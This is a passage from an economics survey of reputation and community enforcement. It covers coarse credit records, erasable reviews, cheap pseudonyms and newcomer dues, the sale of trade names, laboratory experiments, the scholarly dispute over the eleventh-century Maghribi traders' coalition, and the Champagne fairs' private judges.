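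Suppose that an honest loan is worth 1 to a borrower in each period, that defaulting gains 2 more, and that the discount factor δ is 0.95. Lenders exclude defaulters for three periods, which costs a defaulter 2.71, so borrowers with clean records repay. A borrower in the last period of exclusion would also repay a loan, because repaying leaves the record clean next period, while defaulting restarts the exclusion and costs 2.71. A lender can therefore profit by making that loan. Once lenders do this, exclusion lasts only two periods and costs 1.85, which is less than the 2 gained by defaulting. Clean borrowers then start defaulting, and lending collapses. A longer exclusion unravels in the same way over more steps, since lenders will always want to lend to borrowers whose exclusion is about to end.

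Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to give lenders less information. Suppose the record shows only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last three periods. Borrowers who defaulted one or two periods ago will be excluded next period whether or not they repay a loan today. They would lose only 0.86 or 1.76 by defaulting again, so they would default. Lenders cannot distinguish them from borrowers who defaulted three periods ago, who would repay, so lenders refuse everyone with a default on record if a bad loan costs enough. An earlier version, *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017), adds that occasionally lending to borrowers with a recorded default can improve efficiency. Those who default again stay in this pool, which makes it riskier and keeps lenders cautious.

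The collapse under exact records holds only for equilibria that survive small private differences in people's payoffs, which excludes rules that depend on people being exactly indifferent between their options. Wolitzky suggests the result may explain why credit reports are often so coarse.

### Records that traders can edit

In all these models, traders cannot alter their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) instead lets traders decide after each exchange whether to keep the new entry or erase it. One motivation is restaurants that pay customers to withdraw bad reviews. Future partners see the remaining entries but not how many exchanges a trader has had, so they cannot tell whether any are missing.

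A trader who can erase entries can always keep their record from getting worse. Cheating therefore carries no penalty, and the only way to encourage cooperation is to treat traders better as they collect good entries. But treatment can improve only so far, and traders who reach that limit have nothing more to gain, so they cheat from then on. If traders live long enough, either they rarely cooperate before reaching the limit or most of them have already reached it. Pei proves that cooperation almost disappears in both cases, however patient the traders are.

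Some cooperation is possible when lifespans are intermediate. In Pei's construction, juniors are traders who have never cooperated, and seniors have cooperated at least once. Seniors cheat everybody. Juniors cooperate with seniors even though they know they will lose the bag, because cooperating makes them seniors too. Among themselves, juniors cooperate only some of the time. Nobody has a reason to cooperate more than once, so with an average of 20 exchanges in a trading life, at most one bag in 20 is full.

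The arrangement works only if g is larger than ℓ, the condition that ruled out strict cooperation when records were permanent. Juniors must be more willing to leave a full bag for a senior who will cheat them than for someone who might cooperate, and they are, because they give up only ℓ instead of g. If ℓ is at least as large as g, Pei finds no robust equilibrium in which anyone cooperates. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) had already shown that strict cooperation is impossible if traders can erase single entries from their first-order records, which is different from dropping a name and losing the good entries along with the bad.

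### A single mark

Even a short record can have some effect. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies the shortest possible one. People trade twice, once when young with an old partner and once when old with a young partner. Anyone who cheats a cooperator gets a mark, which only the next partner sees. Some people are honest by nature, which here means they cooperate with unmarked partners and cheat marked ones. The rest care only about their own payoffs and differ in how much they would lose if a partner cheated them. The self-interested always cheat when old because they have no later trade to protect, so only their conduct when young is in doubt.

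In the forest trade, a self-interested young trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5 but gives up the chance of a bag worth 20 next time. If only people who are honest by nature would leave that bag, they must make up more than a quarter of the population for the chance to be worth more than the 5 gained by cheating. None of the self-interested young cooperate when the honest share is below a quarter, and all of them do when it is above a half. In between, only those with little to lose from being cheated cooperate.

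When the temptation is stronger, the outcome can depend on what people expect. With g = 2 and an honest share between a half and two thirds, either all the self-interested young cooperate with unmarked partners or none do. If 55 per cent of people are honest by nature, the self-interested young all cooperate once people expect at least 45 per cent of them to do so. If 60 per cent are honest, 24 per cent is enough. Cheating becomes more attractive as forgiveness becomes more likely to clear a person's mark before the next exchange. If marks never survive, all the self-interested young cheat.

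### What people do with records

Experimental results are mixed on how much people use this information. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, had 192 people at Penn State University play 14 rounds with a different partner each time. In each pair, one person could give up $0.25 in some sessions, or $0.75 in others, so that the other received $1.25. Some of the people deciding whether to give knew nothing about the receiver. Others knew whether the receiver had given at their last chance, and some of these also knew whether the receiver's partner in that round had previously given.

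With no information, people gave 75 per cent of the time when giving was cheap and 19 per cent when it was expensive. When giving was expensive, people gave more often in both sessions with second-order information than in either session with first-order information, and more often in both of those than in either session with none. When giving was cheap, people still gave most often with second-order information, but no more often with first-order information than with none. The table shows how often people gave with each kind of information.

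| What the receiver did last time | Giving cost $0.25 | Giving cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *First-order information* | | |
| Gave | 69% | 43% |
| Did not give | 58% | 30% |
| *Second-order information* | | |
| Gave to a giver | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to someone who had not given | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had not given | 75% | 32% |
| Refused a giver | 50% | 29% |

In theory, second-order information matters mainly because it protects people who refuse to give to a cheat. The bottom two rows are consistent with this, but the differences are not statistically significant, and in the expensive version a justified refusal earned almost no credit. The extra information mostly increased the rewards for people who had given. Players knew that the game would end after 14 rounds, so a standard model predicts no giving. In 10 of the 12 sessions, giving was lowest in the last round, which suggests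 that much of the giving was meant to build a reputation.

Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, studied what people want to know about a stranger's past when deciding whether to help. Groups of ten played 100 anonymous rounds in which one player could give up 200 points so that another gained 250. Potential helpers saw three of the receiver's past decisions, and in some groups they could ask what the receiver had known when making one of them. Refusals were the subject of 62.5 per cent of requests when asking was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost 5 points. Players tended to help people who had refused selfish players and to turn away those who had refused helpful ones, but many considered only what the receiver had done. Helping averaged 60 per cent when the extra information was free, 51 per cent when it cost points and 48 per cent when it was unavailable,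 differences small enough to be due to chance.

People evidently care about context, but neither experiment shows that they use it as systematically as good and bad standing would require. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, found that even showing players a plain record of their partners' past play may not by itself raise cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They estimate that some players cheat every time.

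Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2018), in *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*, tested whether it matters what a reputation is used for. They recruited people online to play a prisoner's dilemma for 10 cents. Participants cooperated much less with a partner who had one star out of five, although they did not know what the star was for. Three or five stars made no difference compared with no rating. Telling participants that their partner would rate them did not affect whether they cooperated, even when they were also told that the best-rated people might be invited to a well-paid task later.

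In the last experiment, the researchers told participants that a third person would see their rating and choose a partner from a list of five. In one group, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in an ordinary first game to 69 per cent, and in another it rose from 57 to 70 per cent. Nearly everyone who had cooperated in the first game did so again, and 36 of the 102 who had cheated switched to cooperating.

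This fits the theory of refusal, in which a bad record puts someone at a disadvantage because others choose someone else. The evidence is limited, though, because everyone played the ordinary game first and no group played twice without the prospect of selection. Part of the increase could therefore have come from playing a second time. The promised further game also never took place, and participants who suspected that it wouldn't would have had less reason to change their behaviour.

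## Traders who can return under a new name

Good and bad standing deter cheating only if a bad record stays with the person who earned it. Economists say that traders have cheap pseudonyms when they can drop one name and register another for free. If newcomers then start in good standing, a cheat can exploit a new partner every month. Harsher penalties for bad standing make no difference, because a cheat can escape them by changing names. A cheat never has to accept worse treatment than a newcomer gets, so cheating is unprofitable only if newcomers do worse than established traders.

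### Making newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much worse off traders are when they can return under a new name. In their model, traders meet in random pairs, and newcomers replace a fixed share of them each month. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it.

Their solution is for newcomers to accept some losing trades as dues. Two established traders exchange full bags, and so do two newcomers. When an established trader meets a newcomer, the newcomer leaves a full bag, but in some months, chosen by a public lottery, the established trader leaves an empty one. Traders who break these rules get only empty bags under their current name, so they do best to register again and accept the same terms as any other newcomer.

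Suppose that 5 per cent of traders in the forest trade leave each month, so that γ is 0.95. Cheating gains 5 today. A cheat who returns next month under a new name has a 95 per cent chance of meeting an established trader and, if dues are payable that month, gets 5 instead of 25. Otherwise the cheat meets another newcomer and misses the chance to collect dues, which would have brought in an extra 5. In a month with dues, a new name therefore costs 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 5 = 19.25 on average. If dues are payable in a fraction q of months, cheating does not pay as long as

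0.95 × 19.25 × q ≥ 5,

or q ≥ 0.27. At that level, a newcomer can expect to lose about 5.3 compared with an established trader, the same loss that deters cheats who are free to leave a partner.

Most of this loss is waste, since a newcomer who pays dues loses 20 and the established trader gains only 5. Over an average trading life of 20 exchanges, dues reduce the 300 each trader would gain from honest trade by about 3.9.

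Dues take various forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick cite a 1998 study by Kollock of people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online. A trader without an established reputation had to send their card first and hope that the other trader would send one in return.

### Why other rules do little better

If nobody ever made a mistake, traders would not need to penalize genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. They could give newcomers full bags unless somebody had cheated the month before. A cheat who returned under a new name would then be refused a full bag, so nobody would cheat and no newcomer would ever be penalized. But in a large society somebody makes a mistake almost every month, so newcomers would nearly always be penalized.

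A subtler rule might raise dues after months with unusually many empty bags, so that returning cheats paid more of the total and genuine newcomers less. This fails because one more empty bag hardly changes the expected dues. Collective punishment fails in a large anonymous society for much the same reason. Counting new names does not help either, because Friedman and Resnick assume that honest traders sometimes lose their names by accident and have to register again.

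They prove that when the society is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues. Any equilibrium must give established traders enough of an advantage over newcomers to deter them from cheating and returning under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that advantage is for established traders to cheat newcomers, because part of what the newcomers lose goes to the established traders. In the forest trade, this leaves the established trader with 30 and the newcomer with 5, a total of 15 less than if both had traded honestly. If both left empty bags, they would lose a total of 30, and neither would gain an advantage. A slow start among newcomers works well when partners know nothing about each other's past, but it is more wasteful than dues when everyone can see who is new.

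With the payoffs used in the proof (g = ℓ = 1), dues reduce each trader's lifetime payoff by about half the value of one honest exchange. Greater patience doesn't remove this loss, but a longer trading life spreads it over more exchanges. The average payoff is 0.995 if 1 per cent of traders leave each month and 0.86 if a quarter do, so the loss matters most where many traders come and go.

Letting traders take a new name for free also helps committed cheats. If one trader in a hundred in the forest trade is a committed cheat, honest traders lose a bag to such a cheat in about one exchange in 140, compared with one in 2,000 when cheats cannot shed a bad record.

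### Who suffers from the distrust

Cabral shows that buyers have reason to distrust new names even if they don't want to punish anyone. Suppose half of all sellers are good and supply products that work 90 per cent of the time, while the others' products work 50 per cent of the time. Each seller makes two sales and changes their name if the first product fails. Bad sellers change names more often, so only 42 per cent of new names belong to good sellers. A buyer who would pay 1 for a product that certainly works will pay 0.67 for one from a seller with a new name. They would pay 0.70 if nobody could change names, so good sellers who really are new get 0.03 less for their first sale.

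False identities also cause harm that isn't financial. Friedman and Resnick quote a 1998 press report by Grady about an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members. Someone who claimed to be 15 deceived the group for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, a coordinator began checking that members had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. In another case, a support group exposed a woman as a fraud, and she then joined other groups with new stories.

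### Fees, deposits and identity checks

The simplest alternative to dues is an entry fee. In the forest trade, a fee of 5.3 for each new name would deter cheating, and newcomers could get full bags from the first day. Unlike an empty bag, a fee wastes nothing, because the market can share the money among its existing traders. But people who expect to leave soon will not get their fee back, and others may stay on just to collect their share.

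If the operator keeps the money instead, the fee may drive out the poor without deterring the rich. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which traders stay for ten exchanges on average and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. If g is 1 and an honest exchange is worth 1 to everyone, the fee must be at least 111 to stop the rich from cheating and returning. A poor trader gains at most 10 from a lifetime of honest trade, so no poor trader would join. The operator can make registration slow and tedious instead of charging a fee, but this wastes everyone's time.

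A deposit is cheaper than a fee for honest traders, since they can get it back. But someone has to decide who has cheated and should forfeit it. Fees require no such authority, which Friedman and Resnick count as an advantage. Many internet users in 2001 would have distrusted one.

Verified legal names would make dues unnecessary, because cheats could no longer escape a bad record by changing names. But members of an AIDS support group may not want people they know to learn of their illness, and a seller of illegal drugs can't safely trade under a legal name.

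Friedman and Resnick therefore propose that an intermediary issue each person at most one pseudonym for a given market or group of forums, without learning who uses which name. In their analogy, an applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then use the letter to prove that the pseudonym is their only one. Computers can do the same with an encryption method called a blind signature.

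People could still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others would treat anyone who did as a cheat, so in equilibrium everyone would choose permanent ones. However, in the laboratory experiment in Kamei's *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (2015), a non-negligible share of players hid their identities when they could.

The proposal has other weaknesses. Somebody could use a relative's legal identity to get a second pseudonym, although Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend theirs. An intermediary could also guess who is behind a pseudonym by noticing when it first appears, unless people wait a random time before using it. Someone also has to decide how much each pseudonym should cover. A single name for every auction site would deter cheating more strongly, but a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys may not want buyers to connect the two.

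### Names for sale

A trader who is about to retire has no future trade to lose, so a permanent name alone does not deter cheating. Letting traders sell their names can solve this problem. In the forest trade with dues, a newcomer who could secretly take over an established name would avoid an expected loss of about 5.3, and so would pay up to that much for it. A retiring trader who cheats in the last exchange gains 5 but ruins a name that could sell for about 5.3. The new owner has a similar reason not to cheat right away, because a cheater gains 5 but then has to buy another name or pay dues.

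Kreps suggested in 1990 that owners look after a firm's reputation so that they can pass it on. But Hakenes and Peitz (2006) point out in *Observable Reputation Trading* that his model also has equilibria in which the firm's name has no value. A name is worth buying only if customers expect its owners to protect it.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied a market in which some owners are better at their work than others and customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands. He found that owners always trade names, but that there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. Bad owners have more to gain from buying a good reputation because, unlike good owners, they cannot build one through their work. However, they cannot maintain it for long. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a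 failure.

In a later model, from *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), owners choose how hard to work, and a market for names gives old owners as much incentive to work hard as young ones. Filipovich (2000), however, found that in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve the quality of trade and could make it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, note that good owners may be able to sell their names when they retire, but that this trade can reduce what their reputations earn them while they work.

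Hakenes and Peitz argue that a reputation can survive a visible sale, even though customers have no experience of the new owner. They use German doctors' practices as an example. Privately insured patients pay more than others and are more willing to change doctors. Good doctors bid more for practices with many such patients because they will keep them, whereas a bad doctor would lose many after their first visit. Patients know this, so they can reasonably try the new doctor. Hakenes and Peitz assume that patients know only their own doctor's quality. Everyone can see an online seller's ratings, so a secretly sold account is closer to Tadelis's case, in which bad owners also buy good names.

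### Changing names in the laboratory

Researchers rarely know which new accounts belong to old cheats, so Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, created a market at the University of Bonn where he could tell. He divided 288 students into groups of six buyers and six sellers, who met in changing pairs over 20 rounds. Buyer and seller each started a round with 10 points. The buyer could send some or all of their points to the seller, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller decided how much to return.

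In two of the three versions, buyers rated sellers as good, neutral or bad, and later buyers saw the totals. In one of these two, sellers could erase their ratings before any round and appear as a "new player". Half of each group played from the first round and the rest joined in pairs in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so a "new player" could also be a real newcomer.

| | No ratings | Ratings that sellers could erase | Permanent ratings |
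|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | 5.16 | 6.00 | 7.04 |
| Buyers' average return on the amount sent | 16% | 36% | 61% |
| Buyers' earnings per round | 11.07 | 12.33 | 14.49 |
| Sellers' earnings per round | 19.25 | 19.67 | 19.58 |

Buyers bore the whole loss from name changes, while sellers as a group earned about the same either way. With only eight groups per version, the differences in trust and honesty between the two rating systems are borderline statistically significant. But Wibral found the same pattern in a simpler game in which buyers chose whether to buy and sellers chose whether to ship. When sellers' records were permanent, sellers shipped 88 per cent of orders and buyers bought from new sellers 96 per cent of the time. When sellers could erase their records, those figures were 69 and 52 per cent.

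In the main experiment, sellers erased their ratings in 28 per cent of the rounds in which they could. Among those with exactly one more bad rating than good, 86 per cent erased them. As a result, nine in ten "new players" were returning sellers. Buyers lost 10 per cent on average when they trusted a returning seller, but gained 40 per cent when the seller really was new.

Buyers did penalize new sellers, sending them 4.88 on average, compared with 7.38 when ratings were permanent. But sellers with one more bad rating than good received only 3.29, so they could still gain by starting again under a new name. When sellers could change names, those with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 a round, more than the 18.39 earned by those with mostly good ones. With permanent ratings, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly.

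The penalty for being new in this market was therefore too small to deter cheating. In theory, buyers should treat new sellers as badly as sellers with the worst records, and these buyers would have earned more by sending new sellers nothing. Wibral suggests that some buyers may have thought it wrong to treat a newcomer so harshly.

Even so, many sellers were honest. In the last round, when ratings no longer mattered, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points gave the buyer a return of at least 50 per cent. But buyers could not choose their sellers, and Wibral leaves open how competition would change the results. Sellers have more reason to be honest when they compete for customers, but buyers may be more willing to risk dealing with a doubtful seller if they have to compete for goods.

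## The Maghribi traders of the eleventh century

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants with roots in the Maghrib, the Muslim lands west of Egypt, traded flax, olive oil, pepper and textiles across the Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who wanted to sell flax in Palermo could sail with it, but it was cheaper to ship it to an agent there, who would sell it and send back the proceeds. The agent could keep the money, or report a lower price than the flax had sold for and keep the difference. Unlike the sellers in Wibral's laboratory, an agent who cheated could not easily come back under a new name, because these merchants knew one another's families and home towns.

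Historians know about the Maghribi traders from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with these traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents, along with 55 accounts and 26 court documents. In about three quarters of agency relations, two merchants looked after each other's goods without pay, which historians call formal friendship. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, notes that neither friend could sue the other for doing the job badly.

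### Greif's coalition

Building on an argument from 1989, Greif (1993) proposed in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the merchants kept their agents honest by acting as a coalition. Members shared news about agents, hired only other members and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. An agent could steal goods sent out by a known cheat without being considered a cheat. Because members knew who had cheated, they could punish that person, whereas anonymous traders who rely on contagion punish whoever they trade with next.

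Greif's model explains why merchants would join a boycott on behalf of someone else. In the model, all agents are equally willing to cheat if it pays. A merchant and an agent may have to part for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as bankruptcy or a shift in trade routes, and the agent then looks for another merchant.

The payoffs from the forest trade illustrate this. Suppose that an agent who keeps the goods gets 30 that season, and that an agent without a merchant earns 10 a season elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.95 per season. Each season there is a one in five chance that merchant and agent have to part, and an agent looking for work has a one in two chance of finding it. The table shows the lowest wage at which an agent does at least as well by staying honest as by cheating.

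| Who refuses to hire a cheat | Agent's record | Lowest wage that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim | Clean or not | 22.4 |
| Every merchant | Clean | 11.2 |
| Every merchant | Known cheat | 14.8 |

If only the victim refuses to rehire a cheat, an agent can embezzle 30 and will probably be working for someone else within a season or two, so merchants have to pay well to make the job worth keeping. If every merchant refuses to hire a cheat, an agent who embezzles will earn 10 a season from then on, and a wage only slightly above 10 is enough to deter cheating.

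The last row shows why even merchants who have not been cheated shun a known cheat. An agent with a clean record who cheats would lose the prospect of other work after the present job ends. A known cheat has already lost that prospect and risks only the present job, so a merchant must pay 3.6 more each season to keep such an agent honest. Merchants therefore prefer agents with clean records out of self-interest, even if nobody punishes those who break the boycott. A merchant might still hire the cheat if the cheat's skills were worth more than the extra 3.6.

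This reasoning works only if merchants expect one another to shun cheats. If they expect others to hire cheats, a cheat has as much to lose as anyone else and costs no more to employ, so merchants have no reason to shun him. Greif attributes the first set of expectations, which he calls collectivist, to the Maghribi traders, and the second, which he calls individualistic, to the merchants of Genoa.

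Bernstein points out that the model, in which merchants pay agents an extra wage, is hard to apply to formal friends, who were unpaid. Greif suggested to Bernstein that merchants might have given better service instead of the extra wage, but Bernstein replies that the agent would then have owed better service in return. The model's logic may still hold, because it requires only that an agent be better off inside the circle of merchants than outside it, and access to agents in other ports could have been enough.

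Agents who traded on their own account had more to lose by cheating, because other merchants could withhold money from them or refuse to handle their goods. By Greif's count, 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in the letters acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in twelfth-century Genoa. Greif argued that agents close to retirement also had a reason to stay honest, because sons inherited their fathers' standing and an old man who cheated would harm his children.

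### Five disputed cases

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that no such coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. In their view, the traders combined reputation with the courts, much as European merchants did. An earlier version, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), examines the five cases that Greif offered as direct evidence of collective punishment. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends all five.

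In the first case, Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote in 1055 to Hayyim, an associate in Alexandria who had become ashamed to receive Abun's letters. People were saying that Abun had taken the money of "the Maghribi elder", and the rumoured sum had grown to 1,000 dinars. Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat, had stopped answering Abun's letters.

Greif originally wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun and resumed them only after he had paid compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie found no mention of compensation in the letters Greif cited, and the only reference to Sicily in the 1055 letter is in Hayyim's surname. In their reading of that letter, Abun had faced accusations in court, possibly over an inheritance. By 1059 Abun was doing business with Nahray again.

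Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered, and that the money came from the estate of a Maghribi trader who had died in Jerusalem. In another letter Abun complains that nobody in the region will go into partnership. Abun's letters are good evidence that people avoided a trader who had not harmed them personally, but poor evidence of a boycott that reached Sicily.

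In the second case, from about 1040, Yaqub ibn Allan of Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, an agent in Tunisia, of failing to hand over the proceeds of a sale. Yahya reported that people had turned hostile and that his late father's debtors were withholding payment. Edwards and Ogilvie note that this happened only after a power of attorney had arrived from Egypt, and that a judge then stopped it. Greif thinks the case shows how weak the courts were. Yaqub had already appealed to a court several times without result, and now threatened to tell Jewish communities everywhere what Yahya had done.

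Both readings fit the documents. Third parties imposed the punishment, but a legal document seems to have prompted them to act, and a judge's opinion helped persuade them to stop. The court may have acted here like the third party in Hadfield and Weingast's model, whose ruling other traders use to decide whom to boycott.

The other three cases are less informative:

- Samhun ben Daud of Qayrawan, in Tunisia, complained that letters condemning him had come from creditors in Fustat and reached everyone. Bad news evidently crossed half the Mediterranean, but the letter does not say that anyone stopped trading with him as a result.
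- Maymun ben Khalfa in Palermo assured Nahray that an agent there was blameless and that the quarrel worried everyone. Greif's explanation is that an agent with a bad name has less to lose and so becomes riskier for all who employ him. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the agent was the merchants' official representative, although Greif says that the original text calls him only a respected elder.
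- Khalluf ben Musa in Palermo sold an associate's pepper cheaply and his own for more, then shared the difference, even though he planned to end their dealings. Greif thinks that Khalluf was protecting his name among other merchants, while Edwards and Ogilvie think that he wanted an easy separation. Khalluf also wrote that he would never have entered the partnership had he listened to what people said, so he had evidently ignored a bad report.

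None of the five shows every merchant shunning a cheat. Greif answers that the threat of shunning doesn't require every merchant to take part, as long as merchants can find out about an agent before hiring him.

### Slow news and outsiders

Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled fast enough. They estimate that news of a cheat would have taken many months, possibly years, to reach all the traders. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Reports of cheating were often disputed, and a merchant who could demand compensation had a reason to make false accusations.

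How much the delay matters depends on how tempting it is to cheat. By the rough calculation used earlier for contagion, punishment that takes up to 27 months can still deter cheating when g is 1/3 and the monthly discount factor is 0.95. If g is 10, it must arrive within two months. Even slow news could therefore have deterred agents from stealing a little from the price of each cargo, but not from running off with an unusually valuable one. Greif observes that the agents who ended up in court seem to have cheated when it was particularly profitable. One was carrying a very large sum and had taken up alchemy, so he probably did not expect to depend on trade for his future income.

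The two sides also disagree about how often the Maghribi traders worked with outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie list partnerships with Muslims and quote a description of one merchant's "whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". Greif traced their references and found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, in documents that mention at least 550 Maghribi ones, or less than 2 per cent. The count supports Greif's claim that merchants mostly dealt within the group. But under his 1989 definition, members hired *only* members. His 2012 version predicts that outsiders will be rare, because they have less to lose by cheating a member. Common language and family ties could have produced the same pattern without any boycott.

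### What the courts could do

In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie wrote that the traders used the legal system widely. Merchants registered partnerships by deed, had courts certify their accounts and letters, and sued over unpaid debts. In one instance the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay.

Greif accepts that the traders used courts, but asks whether a court could keep an overseas agent honest. According to Greif, the cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cite include at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents, none of which went before a Muslim court. One case from 1085 accounts for 13 of their references. Edwards and Ogilvie now argue that the Geniza under-represents lawsuits, because Muslim courts kept records in Arabic script and the Geniza was meant for papers in Hebrew characters. Greif responds that the Geniza contains many legal papers in both scripts,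 including some about the same merchants' estates, and that the merchants would have mentioned lawsuits in their letters.

Counting cases can't show how well courts or boycotts deterred cheating. A court that deters cheating perfectly will hear few cases, and so will a court that nobody trusts. The same is true of boycotts, since merchants rarely have to carry out a threat that works.

The Jewish court could not force an unwilling defendant to appear or independently check an agent's report, and it awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. In the 1085 case, a merchant had waited about ten years for a partner to send money or accounts before going to court. Merchants could have chosen paid agency, which gave them more legal protection, but they mostly relied on formal friendship, which gave them the least. This suggests that they did not depend on courts to make agents work honestly,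 though courts may well have mattered more for debts and formal partnerships.

Goldberg's *Making Reputation Work* (2011) accepts much of the criticism but finds that the business community did help to enforce agreements as a group, though not in the way Greif proposed. Greif quotes Goldberg's 2005 dissertation as saying that merchants turned to their community more than to the law when an agent misbehaved. By 2012 Goldberg had become more sceptical. Bernstein quotes Goldberg's book of that year as finding no evidence that the community ever excluded a full-fledged merchant or had the power to. Bernstein also quotes an article that calls reputation "a very minor plank" on top of markets and legal institutions.

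Bernstein, who studied the roughly 200 letters available in English, thinks reputation could have worked without a coalition. Merchants in each port knew one another well, and a few large traders in each port corresponded with several people in the others, so news could reach most merchants through a few intermediaries. Where letters did not travel regularly, more than half of the transactions that merchants described led to a complaint about the agent or a report of loss. This fits the idea that news kept agents honest, but merchants in those places also knew less about prices, so they had more reason to suspect innocent agents.

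### How large such a community can grow

Greif's model does not show how far a community like this can expand. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models traders spread across geographic, economic or social space. Trade with distant partners offers larger gains, but people mostly meet those near them, and news of cheating also travels mostly among neighbours. Dixit finds that honesty is self-enforcing only between traders who are close enough to each other. All traders are honest with one another only if the world is small. If it grows beyond that size, they are likely to start cheating even some partners they used to treat honestly.

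Suppose, for example, that towns form a ring and the chance of dealing with any particular town halves with each step away from home. A trader who cheats gains 5. The news reaches the victim's town and the two towns next to it, and the cheat loses 15 if the next partner has heard. After that, everyone forgets.

With five towns, if a trader cheats someone two steps away, there is a 40 per cent chance that the next partner will have heard. The expected loss is 6, which is more than the gain from cheating, so traders are honest with everyone. With two more towns, the trader deals with the old towns less often, so the chance falls to 32 per cent and the expected loss to 4.8. The gain from cheating someone two steps away is now greater than the expected loss, so traders are honest only with their own town and the two next to it.

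A court with the power to punish would be useless in the ring of five towns, where everyone is already honest. In the ring of seven, about 27 per cent of exchanges take place between towns too far apart for honesty, and traders average 20.9 instead of 25. A court that made everyone honest at a cost of 3 per exchange would raise the average to 22. The court would be worth having, but traders would still be worse off than in the smaller ring unless the more distant trade was valuable enough to make up the difference. Dixit reaches the same general conclusion, that costly enforcement helps only when the world is large enough, and that even then traders may be no better off than in a small community that governs itself.

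Traders can also extend their reach by improving the flow of news. Dixit, in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, models a market in which a monitor in each locality detects cheating there and reports it to monitors elsewhere. The large merchants in Bernstein's account may have played a similar part informally. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, whose historical case is precolonial Africa, adds that people in a large and varied population can sometimes trade honestly if they first send costly or visible signals of trustworthiness.

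*Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* treats Greif's comparison of the Maghribi traders with the Genoese as an instance of formal law overtaking private networks as trade grows. The history supports this only weakly. Greif says the records cannot be used to test which system was more efficient. Merchants' letters become scarcer in the Geniza after about 1160, but Edwards and Ogilvie offer other explanations: the richest merchants moved away from the synagogue to New Cairo, European fleets pushed Jewish and Muslim traders out of the western Mediterranean, and an association of Muslim merchants obtained a legal monopoly over much of the trade in the early thirteenth century.

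## Private judges at the Champagne fairs

The Maghribi traders could pass on news of a cheat because they wrote to one another constantly and knew one another's families. Merchants at the Champagne fairs often lacked these ties. From about 1180 until the end of the thirteenth century, these fairs in what is now north-eastern France were the centre of long-distance trade in Europe. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. Four towns took turns holding six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks. Merchants often showed only samples and promised to deliver or pay later, and a merchant might be back in Genoa by the time he broke his promise.

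Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a judge could help without any power over merchants who had left the fair. In their model, no two merchants meet twice, and nothing a merchant does can affect any of their later partners, even indirectly. Contagion therefore never reaches a cheat, and without a judge everybody cheats.

### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

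The judge hears complaints and keeps a list of merchants who have ignored an order to pay. Each trade goes through six steps:

1. Each merchant can pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. Both learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade.
3. A victim of cheating can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having paid the fee in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim a certain sum.
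5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Merchants trade honestly if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they both cheat, which amounts to not trading.

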